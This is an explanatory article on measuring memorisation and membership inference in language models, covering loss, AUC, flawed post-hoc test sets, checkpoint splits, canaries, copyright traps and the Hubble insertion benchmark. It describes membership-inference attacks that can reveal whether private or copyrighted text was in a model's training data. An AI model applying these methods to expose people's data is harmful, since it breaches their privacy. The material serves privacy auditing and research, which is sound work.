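# Measuring memorisation and membership inference in language models by inserting known texts into training data

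## Memorisation, membership inference and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Memorisation is the general name for the traces that some of these documents leave in the model. For example, a model may give the next line of a song, a person's date of birth or the answer to a test question because that exact text was in its training data. Membership inference uses such traces in a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data.

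Memorisation and membership inference are hard to measure on commercial models because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Researchers can instead train their own models. They add chosen texts to ordinary training data in a known number of copies, keep similar texts out, and check every measurement against their record of what was included. The fullest example is *HUBBLE*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on English web text, with and without added book passages, biographies and test questions.

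### Next-token prediction and loss

Before training, a program splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over billions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that predicts text well.

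Loss is the quantity that training pushes down. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, define it as the average negative log-probability per token:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the true tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. Half of the total comes from the last token, which had the lowest probability. If training on this text raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the loss drops to 0.48. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The loss is an average rather than a sum so that long texts don't score higher just because they have more tokens.

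### Three senses of memorisation

In the weakest sense of the word, a model has memorised a text if training on the text lowered its loss on it. An observer usually has only the final loss. A loss of 0.48 may come from training on the text, or the text may be a stock phrase that any competent model predicts well. Wei and colleagues list this among the questions that are hard to settle by studying a finished model, since it can be difficult to tell a simple sentence from one repeated many times in training.

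People outside the field usually use "memorisation" to mean that a model reproduces the wording of a text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, call this extraction and treat it as an observable consequence of memorisation. Extraction can be more or less likely, because models commonly pick each token by a weighted random draw. In the example above, the chance of drawing all four true tokens in a row is the product of their probabilities, which rose from 0.01 before training to 0.144 after it, or from one attempt in a hundred to about one in seven. Yet a model set to pick the most likely token every time might never produce the text, since the last token has a probability of only 0.4 and another token could have 0.5. Loss can therefore fall a long way without any verbatim output. A model can also reproduce text without having memorised any particular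 document, as when it continues a list of the days of the week.

Counterfactual memorisation deals with both problems by making the comparison explicit. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the expected performance on a text of models trained with it, minus the expected performance of models trained without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

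Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is a measure of performance. For $M$, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not.

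An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that were not. An automatically written notice about stock options scored 0.04, because the data contained many other notices from the same template and models not trained on this one learned its wording from those. Very hard texts also scored low, because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

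The stock-options notice shows how much the senses of memorisation can differ. A model may be able to recite a text that appears a thousand times, yet the text will score near zero if the comparison removes only one copy. An insertion benchmark measures something slightly different, because it inserts either all the copies of a text or none, but both comparisons measure a causal effect. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a data point in the training set. Under that definition, lower loss, reproduction and a preference for the seen wording over a paraphrase are ways the effect can appear.

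### Membership inference and its two scores

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training data (a member) or a fresh example from the same source (a non-member). The attacker may query the model and must say which it received.

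An attack gives each text a score and classifies it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text as the score and treats low loss as evidence of membership.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack catches, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Researchers summarise the trade in two ways:

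- AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.
- The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of members caught when only a set share of non-members, such as 1%, may be wrongly flagged.

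A toy example shows how they differ. Five members have losses of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1, and five non-members have losses of 1.5, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.6. The non-member at 1.5 could be a standard legal notice, which any model would find easy to predict. The table ranks the ten texts from most to least likely to be members, according to loss and according to a hypothetical second attack.

| Rank | Loss attack | Rival attack |
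|---|---|---|
| 1 | non-member (1.5) | member |
| 2 | member (2.0) | member |
| 3 | member (2.2) | non-member |
| 4 | member (2.4) | non-member |
| 5 | non-member (2.5) | member |
| 6 | member (2.6) | non-member |
| 7 | non-member (2.9) | member |
| 8 | member (3.1) | member |
| 9 | non-member (3.3) | non-member |
| 10 | non-member (3.6) | non-member |

The AUC is the fraction of member/non-member pairs in which an attack ranks the member higher. There are 25 pairs here. Under the loss attack, the members with losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 each outrank four non-members, the member at 2.6 outranks three and the member at 3.1 outranks two. That makes 17 of the 25 pairs, an AUC of 0.68. Under the rival attack, the top two members each outrank five non-members, the third outranks three and the last two outrank two each, which also makes 17 pairs and an AUC of 0.68.

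If no false positives are allowed, the loss attack identifies no members, because its threshold must be above the legal notice, a non-member that ranks higher than every member. The rival attack identifies two of the five members, a true positive rate of 40%. If one non-member in five may be wrongly flagged, the loss attack leads by 60% to 40%. With five non-members, the false positive rate can only be measured in steps of 20%. Measuring at a false positive rate of 1% takes at least 100 non-members.

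Whether a false positive rate of 20% is tolerable depends on how rare members are. Suppose an author runs the loss attack on 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. At the 20% setting, the attack flags 60 members and 1,980 non-members, so about 3% of the flagged texts are members.

Carlini and colleagues observed this failure when they ran the loss attack on an image classifier. The attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. It was better at recognising non-members, and correctly ruled out all of the 1% of images with the highest loss. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks on an image dataset that both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one of them fails when the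 false positive rate has to be low.

Average accuracy can also fail to show that an attack is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. It seriously breaches the privacy of those few users, but its accuracy is 50.05%, the same as that of a useless attack that does very slightly better than chance for everyone. AUC is still a reasonable summary of whether training left any detectable trace across a set of texts. It is a poor guide to whether to believe a claim that a particular text was in the training data, and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the figure to use for that.

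### Why people want these measurements

According to Meeus and colleagues, early studies of membership inference on language models mostly concerned privacy and security. Studies of copyright and test contamination came later, as researchers turned to the huge datasets of web text used for pretraining.

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Most concern the act of training, but two decisions of November 2025 depended on whether the model itself contains a copy. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court held memorisation in the model to be an act of reproduction, in a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought over song lyrics. An English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Munich court later ruled the same way against the music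 generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. Lemley and Cooper expect that courts will find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. If they are right, reproduction will be the sense of memorisation that matters most in court, far more than a small drop in loss.

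A model can leak private information without reproducing any of its training text. For example, anyone who can show that a person's record was in a medical dataset has learned something about that person's health. Even and colleagues note that data protection authorities now recommend attack-based tests to measure leakage and to help decide whether a trained model counts as personal data.

Test contamination is a problem for model developers themselves, because a model's score no longer measures skill alone if the model trained on the test questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce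 the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem, which is good evidence of exposure. How much the exposure raised their scores is a counterfactual question, and answering it would require training the same models without the tasks.

### Random insertion

Nobody can observe that counterfactual for one text in one model, because the model either trained on the text or did not. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training hundreds of small models. Training that many larger models would take too much computation. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours of processor time to train a suite of about twenty models and run experiments with them.

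Random insertion can estimate the average effect of training on a text, but not the effect for any single text. The experimenters gather a pool of texts, randomly choose which of them enter the training data, and train one model on the result. The draw ignores a text's age, subject, style and difficulty, so members and non-members differ in these only by chance, and chance matters less as the pool grows. The only systematic difference between the groups is that the model was trained on the members. Even and colleagues compare the design to a randomised controlled trial, with the complication that all the texts share one model and can affect one another's scores. If the members have a lower average loss by more than chance would explain, training lowered it. If an attack ranks members above non-members, it has detected an effect of training rather than a difference such as publication date,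 which separated the two groups in many earlier test sets.

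## Why test sets assembled after training mislead

In most early tests of membership inference on language models, researchers attacked models that other people had already trained. They assembled members and non-members afterwards from informed guesses about the training data, not by random draw. Meeus and colleagues call such test sets post-hoc. By September 2024 they had counted at least ten new attacks that relied on post-hoc sets, all with high reported scores. Several groups showed that year that these scores were poor evidence of membership, and their results are the background to today's insertion benchmarks.

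### Publication dates as labels

The best-known post-hoc test set is WikiMIA, from 2023, which consists of snippets from Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 serve as members, because language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia. Pages from after the start of 2023 serve as non-members, because they cannot be in the training data of a model trained before then. The same set therefore works for any model trained between the two dates.

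The paper that introduced WikiMIA used it to test an attack called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least likely tokens in a text. Texts the model has never seen are expected to contain more tokens with a very low probability. The attack reached an AUC of 0.74 on LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta. On BookMIA, a companion set, it reached 0.88 against OpenAI's GPT-3. BookMIA's members came from books that GPT-3 was known to have memorised, and its non-members came from books first published in 2023 or later.

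The labels in such sets are mostly right, but the two groups differ in more than membership. A model may have a lower loss on the older Wikipedia pages because it trained on them, or because the newer pages concern people and events that appear nowhere in its training data. Either could produce an AUC of 0.74.

### Guessing membership without the model

A blind baseline helps show how much the second explanation could account for. This classifier guesses membership from the text alone, without querying the model, so it cannot detect any effect of training. If texts were assigned at random to be members or non-members, its AUC should be about 0.5.

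Meeus and colleagues built a classifier that used only word counts. For each test set, they counted how often each reasonably common word occurred in each text, ignoring word order (a "bag of words"). They trained a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%. On WikiMIA it reached an AUC of 0.99, far above the 0.74 of the attack that had access to a model. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA it reached 0.94, partly from fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because the older and newer books wrote contractions differently.

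A set of Project Gutenberg books shows how hard such differences are to remove. The set was restricted to books first published between 1850 and 1910 to avoid this problem. The members were books added to the website before a certain date, and the non-members were added later. The word-count classifier still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the website had changed its standard notices in the meantime. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The later additions also had fewer old spellings such as "mediæval" and fewer racial slurs.

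Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached the same conclusion in the same week. They beat the best reported attack on all eight published test sets they examined. The table gives five of their comparisons.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
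| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the baselines are very simple. For WikiMIA, classifying a snippet as a member if its latest date falls before 2023 catches 52.3% of members at the same false positive rate, more than the best attack does. For the first arXiv set, Das and colleagues flagged any paper that cited only work from before 2022. This caught 10.6% of the members with no false positives, because a paper published in March 2023 nearly always cites something recent.

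The last row comes from Meeus and colleagues' attempt to repair the method. They took members from the last month before a model's cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) and non-members from the month after. The word-count AUC fell to 0.53 and the attacks did little better than chance. Das and colleagues still found differences between the months. For example, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. But a lead of 2.7% to 2.5% is too small to mean much, and the narrow window seems to remove most of the problem. However, the test covers only two months of text, and it requires a source that publishes thousands of documents a month and a model whose cutoff is known.

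A strong blind baseline shows that an attack could have relied on the same clues, but doesn't prove that it did. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues tested this more directly. They kept WikiMIA's newer articles as non-members but replaced the older ones with older Wikipedia text that the target model had not trained on. Neither group was in the training data, so there was no membership to detect. Min-K% Prob still ranked the older text as more member-like, with an AUC of about 0.7, close to its score on the original set.

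Researchers continued to assemble test sets after training despite these findings. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports blind tests of several newer text and image benchmarks, and most of the benchmarks had severe differences between members and non-members.

### Near-chance results on a random split

A fair test was already possible on a few open models. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia family of models on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection with a randomly chosen test portion that was kept out of training. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, and ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

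The attacks barely beat chance. Across the whole Pile, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.51 on the largest model, and the best attack reached 0.56. The best attack subtracts the loss of a second model, called a reference model, on the same text, to correct for text that any model would predict well. Of the seven sources that Duan and colleagues examined separately, GitHub code was the only one where any attack had an AUC above 0.6.

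They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. On the largest model, the loss attack's score rose from 0.52 to 0.68 and the reference attack's from 0.58 to 0.80. The model, the attacks and the source of the members had not changed, so the later non-members alone made attacks that had nearly failed appear to succeed.

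Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak results. The first is that language models usually train on a huge corpus about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. In a separate set of models trained for several passes over the same data, the attacks improved steadily with the number of passes. The second is that members and non-members often share phrases and passages, which makes them harder to tell apart.

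Removing non-members that resemble the training data reduces shared passages, but it also means the split is no longer random. Duan and colleagues tried a strict filter, which kept only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. The loss attack's AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Meeus and colleagues later ran their word-count classifier on the filtered papers and also got 0.78, even though the classifier is blind, meaning it doesn't use the language model. The filter had left unusual papers as non-members, while the members were still ordinary ones. Even with a much milder filter, the blind AUC on the GitHub code was 0.68, which may explain why code had looked like an exception.

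### From single texts to whole datasets

Maini and colleagues responded to the weak results by asking whether a model trained on a body of work rather than on a single text. This is usually what an author wants to know, and a signal too faint to classify one paragraph can become clear over many. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The attack is close to useless on one text, but the average scores of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would differ by about four standard errors.

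Their method, dataset inference, needs two sets of texts: the published work that the model may have trained on, and comparable private work that it cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. It has three steps:

1. Run 52 attacks and variants on part of each set.
2. Fit a linear model that learns which attack scores separate the two sets for this kind of text.
3. Apply the linear model to the remaining texts, and use a statistical test to check whether the published texts score as more member-like on average.

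On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method distinguished training text from test text in all 20 sources in the Pile, with p-values of 0.01 or less. It produced no false positives when both sets came from the test portion, but some other ways of handling extreme scores did.

This method also works only if the two sets differ in nothing but membership. Maini and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts of a book as the private set. But editors change drafts before publication, and a systematic difference between drafts and finished chapters could produce a low p-value even for a model trained on neither.

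### Machine-written and matched non-members

Another idea was to have a language model write the non-members. Freshly generated text cannot have been in the training data, and it does not have to come from a later period. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested this on GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They had several text generators continue the first 30 tokens of each human-written non-member.

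The loss attack had an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members were human-written Wikipedia text. (Those non-members had been filtered for low overlap, which probably inflated the figure.) The AUC fell to 0.20 when the non-members were continuations written by Meta's Llama 3.1, so the attack ranked the machine-written text as more member-like in about 80% of pairs. When GPT-Neo wrote the continuations itself, the AUC of a refined version of Min-K% Prob fell to 0.02. This happens because a generator chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other language models tend to assign them high probability too. The generated text therefore has a low loss, which these attacks treat as a sign of training.

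Only the zlib attack, which divides a text's loss by its size after ordinary file compression, kept an AUC above 0.5 throughout. Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that it may be more robust, but on Wikipedia its AUC was 0.62 with human-written non-members and 0.96 with continuations by Llama 2, although the members and the target model were the same. Most of that 0.96 must come from the difference between human and machine text, which in this case happened to raise the AUC rather than lower it.

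A more careful approach is to choose members that match the non-members. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They searched that data for members with the same word frequencies and lengths as the non-members and, where the sources allowed, the same dates and quality. Their word-count baseline scored within 0.02 of chance on every source. Zlib was the best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68.

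Dropping the matching changed AUCs by as much as 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about mathematics, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and the zlib attack's fell by 0.31. A biased test set can therefore reverse the ranking of two attacks as well as exaggerate how well they work.

Much of the 0.68 comes from purpose-built mathematics datasets, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Shi and colleagues also removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Matching word frequencies may not fully undo the effect of that filter, because a text can use ordinary words in unusual sequences.

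### Comparing text from before and after a checkpoint

The strongest alternative to inserting texts is to use the random shuffle that developers already apply to the training data before training. Some developers publish both the shuffled order and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. At any checkpoint, the model has trained on the texts before that point but not on the texts after it, and only the shuffle determined which texts came before and which came after.

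Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, turned this into a general procedure:

1. Take a model with public training data, a recorded training order and saved checkpoints. Its developers will have cut the documents into chunks of fixed length, removed duplicates and shuffled the result.
2. Choose a checkpoint within the first pass over the data. Later on, the model starts to see the same chunks again, and there are no true non-members left to sample.
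3. Sample members from the chunks before the checkpoint and non-members from the chunks after it.
4. Train blind classifiers on the two groups, to check that the text alone does not reveal membership.
5. Run the attacks on the model as it was at the checkpoint.

If a model trains on four chunks in the shuffled order 2, 4, 1, 3 and a checkpoint is saved after the first three, chunks 2, 4 and 1 are members and chunk 3 is a non-member.

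For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000 and took non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which roughly complete the first pass. For the first version of OLMo, with seven billion parameters, they used step 400,000 and took non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000. They tried four ways of turning text into numbers for the blind classifiers, from word counts to the output of a small language model. The classifiers' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.51 for both model families.

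Six attacks on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none of these results was significantly above chance (0.5). Five attacks on OLMo had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521. At a false positive rate of 1%, one attack identified 2.5% of members on the smallest Pythia model but only 0.6% on the largest.

With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of these AUCs is about 0.013, so the experiment could easily miss a true AUC of 0.51 or 0.52. It also left out the reference attack, which performed best in the tests by Duan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues point to later work in which attacks that use much more compute, because they require training many reference models, succeeded on pretraining data. The result is best read as evidence about attacks that use little compute on texts that a model has seen about once.

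Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) had used checkpoints in a similar way for an earlier benchmark in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, taking OLMo members from before step 100,000 and non-members from steps 400,000 to 500,000. They also built easier and harder versions by selecting members and non-members that were less or more alike in meaning. Those versions help researchers study how attacks respond to such differences, but selecting texts this way loses the protection that shuffling the training data gives against systematic differences between the two groups. Wang and colleagues add that the earlier benchmark had no blind baselines to check its splits.

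The checkpoint method has several advantages over insertion. It requires no new training, uses natural text in the same proportions as the training data, and can supply almost unlimited members. But it cannot be used on models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers do not publish the training data and its order.

The method has other limits because it relies on a draw that someone else made. Researchers cannot control how many copies of a text the model sees. Developers remove duplicates, so most members appear about once, where the signal is weakest, and the method cannot show how memorisation grows with repetition. Researchers also cannot choose the texts, and the shuffled corpus may contain few or none of the ones they need, such as invented biographies, passages from particular books or questions from a particular exam. Both the copy counts and the texts have to be chosen before training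 begins.

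## Choosing the texts to insert

An inserted text should be one the model could not have learned from any other source, but it should also resemble the books, personal records and test questions people worry about. These aims conflict, since a text such as a random string fully meets the first requirement but hardly resembles any of that material.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted random strings that they called canaries, after the canary in a coal mine. A canary has a fixed format and a random secret. In "The random number is 281265017", the secret is the nine digits. The experimenters draw the secret at random, add the sentence to the training data and train the model as usual. They then check how highly the model ranks the true secret among all the secrets they could have drawn. Their measure is exposure:

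$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates and $r$ is the canary's rank, where rank 1 is the candidate with the highest probability under the model.

Suppose the canary is "The door code is 7305". There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13.3. If the model ranks the true code fifth, the exposure is $13.3 - \log_2 5$, or about 11.0. If it ranks the code first, the exposure is 13.3, the maximum. A code that was never inserted is equally likely to land at any rank, so its median exposure is about 1, and it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the top five.

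The codes not drawn for insertion serve as non-members, with the same format and difficulty as the inserted code. Loss alone does not provide this comparison.

In their demonstration, they added the nine-digit canary to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network with about 600,000 parameters. The canary ranked first among a billion candidates, for an exposure of 29.9. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed in one digit. But the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so a program that always chose the most likely digit would have gone wrong at the first step. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses random codes and exposure because comparing likelihoods can detect slight memorisation when the model's generated text shows none.

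Exposure scores are hard to compare across types of canary because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. A score of 13 is about the maximum for a four-digit code but less than half the maximum for a nine-digit number. Exposure is also slow to compute exactly, since every candidate must be ranked. Experimenters can rank the canary against a random sample instead, but a sample of 1,000 cannot distinguish an exposure of 10 from one of 25. For strongly memorised canaries, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the candidates' scores and extrapolated from it.

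### Copyright traps

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for authors to test whether a model trained on their work. It adapts a practice of mapmakers, who sometimes added a fictitious street to a map so that they could recognise copies. The author hides a unique, machine-written sequence many times in a document, then runs a membership inference attack on that sequence. A publisher could place the sequence in an invisible part of a web page, where a scraper would collect it but readers would not see it.

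The test used CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that its developers trained on three trillion tokens. Meeus and colleagues used another model, LLaMA-2 7B, to write traps of 25, 50 and 100 tokens. They sorted these into ten groups by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and measures how poorly a model predicts a text. They then inserted each trap 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times at random points in a different public-domain book. They generated the non-member traps with the same LLaMA model but a different random seed, so the attack could not succeed just by recognising machine-written text.

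The table gives the AUC of an attack that divides the model's loss on a trap by LLaMA-2's loss on the same trap. Each AUC is calculated from 500 members and 500 non-members.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

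The standard error is about 0.018, so the figures below 0.53 are indistinguishable from chance. Only long traps with many copies were clearly detectable, and the model saw the books twice, which doubled the number of exposures. Even so, the best traps worked much better than existing methods, which had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52 on books without traps.

More surprising traps were easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from roughly 0.65 for the least surprising to 0.8 for the most surprising. Each of the ten levels of surprise had only 50 traps, so the individual figures are noisy, but the correlation between surprise and AUC across levels was 0.72. Meeus and colleagues also found that passages repeated more often in the Pile tended to be less surprising, so studies that rely on natural repetition can confound the effect of repetition with the effect of wording.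 The trap experiment avoids this because each level of surprise appears equally often at each number of copies.

Exact repetition also makes traps easy to remove, because developers often delete repeated passages before training. To avoid this, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, varied the copies slightly. In one test, they further trained a finished model on books with ten versions of each trap. Replacing four of about 100 tokens in each variant lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

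### Which canaries models memorise most easily

An auditor who inserts canaries to check for leaks wants strings that the model memorises readily, because a string it fails to memorise can make the model seem safer than it is. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that earlier audits underestimated leakage because their canaries were too basic. They designed more effective canaries and tested them on several families of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a smaller dataset.

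Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the comparison in pretraining. They ran ten experiments in a single training run, retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Canaries with rare tokens left the strongest trace, followed by canaries built with the help of a model and then by random tokens, the same order that Panda and colleagues found. Inserting 16 copies of a rare-token canary instead of one doubled its measured risk.

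A model assigns very low probability to random tokens, so low probability alone cannot explain what it memorises. A plausible reason for the advantage of rare tokens is that few other documents contain them, so later training does little to overwrite what the model learned from the canary.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared methods on data that the model saw only once. The strongest signal came from a watermark that adds random noise to the numbers representing each token inside the model. A canary with one rare token came second, and a loss attack on ordinary text found no signal. The watermark is more a change to the training process than a choice of text, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on what the experimenters insert. A readily memorised canary approximates the worst case, so its score does not measure the risk for an ordinary email.

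The best canary also depends on the test. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) considers an attacker who can see a model's synthetic text but not the model. Unusual canaries work poorly in this case, because a model that has memorised one may never write anything like it. Canaries that begin like the surrounding data and end in something unusual are more likely to influence the generated text. For audits in general, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes an intermediate kind of canary, generated by a language model at a high temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often.

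### Passages, people and test questions in Hubble

Wei and colleagues chose most of Hubble's texts to resemble material that causes trouble in practice. The texts cover copyright, privacy and test contamination.

The copyright texts are 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books, which are free to share. One group comes from books with more than 5,000 downloads and another from books with fewer than 100. The split tests the hypothesis that models memorise a text better when the training data contains much related material, as it probably does for a famous novel. Popularity made little difference to memorisation.

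A third group of passages, which stands in for news, comes from about 1,500 Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues found these by starting from the pages "2023" and "2024" and keeping only articles written after the base corpus was collected. WikiMIA also used new articles, but only as non-members. Hubble picks members at random from the new passages, so a passage's date doesn't indicate whether it is a member.

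Copyright generally protects a text's wording but not its facts. To isolate wording, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other, some from news and others from Wikipedia and the question site Quora. They inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and held out the other. A model may prefer the simpler sentence in a given pair, but across many pairs that preference should favour the inserted sentence only half the time. If the model prefers the inserted sentences consistently more than half the time, that is an effect of training.

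The texts inserted to study privacy were biographies, some fictional and some real. The real ones are the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights judgments, which describe the person bringing the case. An earlier project had marked the personal details in them.

Wei and colleagues also inserted conversations from Personachat, a dataset in which people were paid to chat while playing assigned characters. They gave one speaker in each chat a random username, such as FloodBassoon371. That user calls dancing a "ticket to fame" and says they hate country music. The character description used for the chat mentions an amazing dancer who cringes at country music, but it was left out of the training data. If the model can link the username to the description, it has revealed something that no training document states outright.

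For test contamination, they inserted questions from five established test sets and two recent ones, together with the answers.

| Test set | Task | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Answer a factual question | The question and its answer |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | The completed sentence, or a multiple-choice version with the answer |
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions in 57 subjects | The standard test prompt and the correct option |
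| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation of a passage | The passage with the correct continuation |
| PIQA | Choose the answer that makes physical sense | The question with the correct answer |
| ELLie (recent) | Work out what a sentence leaves unsaid | The sentence with its omission |
| MUNCH (recent) | Tell an apt metaphor from an inapt one | The apt sentence only |

The established sets range from easy to hard, which lets researchers study how memorisation interacts with skill, but copies of them are widespread on the web. The two recent sets, ELLie and MUNCH, postdate the base corpus, so accidental copies are less likely. However, many ELLie items share a sentence, which spoiled the comparison between inserted and held-out items. MUNCH was too easy. Even the standard models, which had trained on none of the inserted texts, got more than 96% right. This left little room for accuracy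 to rise, so Wei and colleagues also compared losses.

### Generating a fictional biography

The fictional biographies draw on YAGO, a large public database of facts about real people and places. A program uses its statistics to create people who don't exist. One of them is Dora Sloan:

1. The program draws a nationality and an occupation at random. Dora is from the United States and is a competitive diver.
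2. It draws a name, a birthplace and a university that fit the nationality. Dora's surname is Sloan, she was born in Phoenix, Arizona, and she attended an American college.
3. It draws a date of birth, an email address and a long random identifier, without regard to the nationality. Dora's date of birth is May 15, 1968.
4. It writes the details into short sentences in a fixed order: nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and identifier.

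The second step makes the biographies believable. If the program drew every detail independently, it would produce many unlikely people, such as someone with a Finnish name, a Brazilian birthplace and a Korean university. But the step also makes the details predictable from one another. In another example from Wei and colleagues, Philip Kivikko is from Finland and was born in Kitee. A reader who knows that Kitee is a Finnish town can infer the country without having seen the biography.

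The standard models could also name the right nationality from a name alone often enough to matter, although they had never trained on the biographies. They had learned from ordinary web text which names are common in which countries. The United States is also the most frequent nationality in the set, so it is the best default guess.

A correct answer about nationality is weak evidence of memorisation unless the model does better on inserted people than on held-out ones. The held-out people are a better comparison than the standard model, because training on thousands of these biographies also makes a model better at predicting new ones of the same kind.

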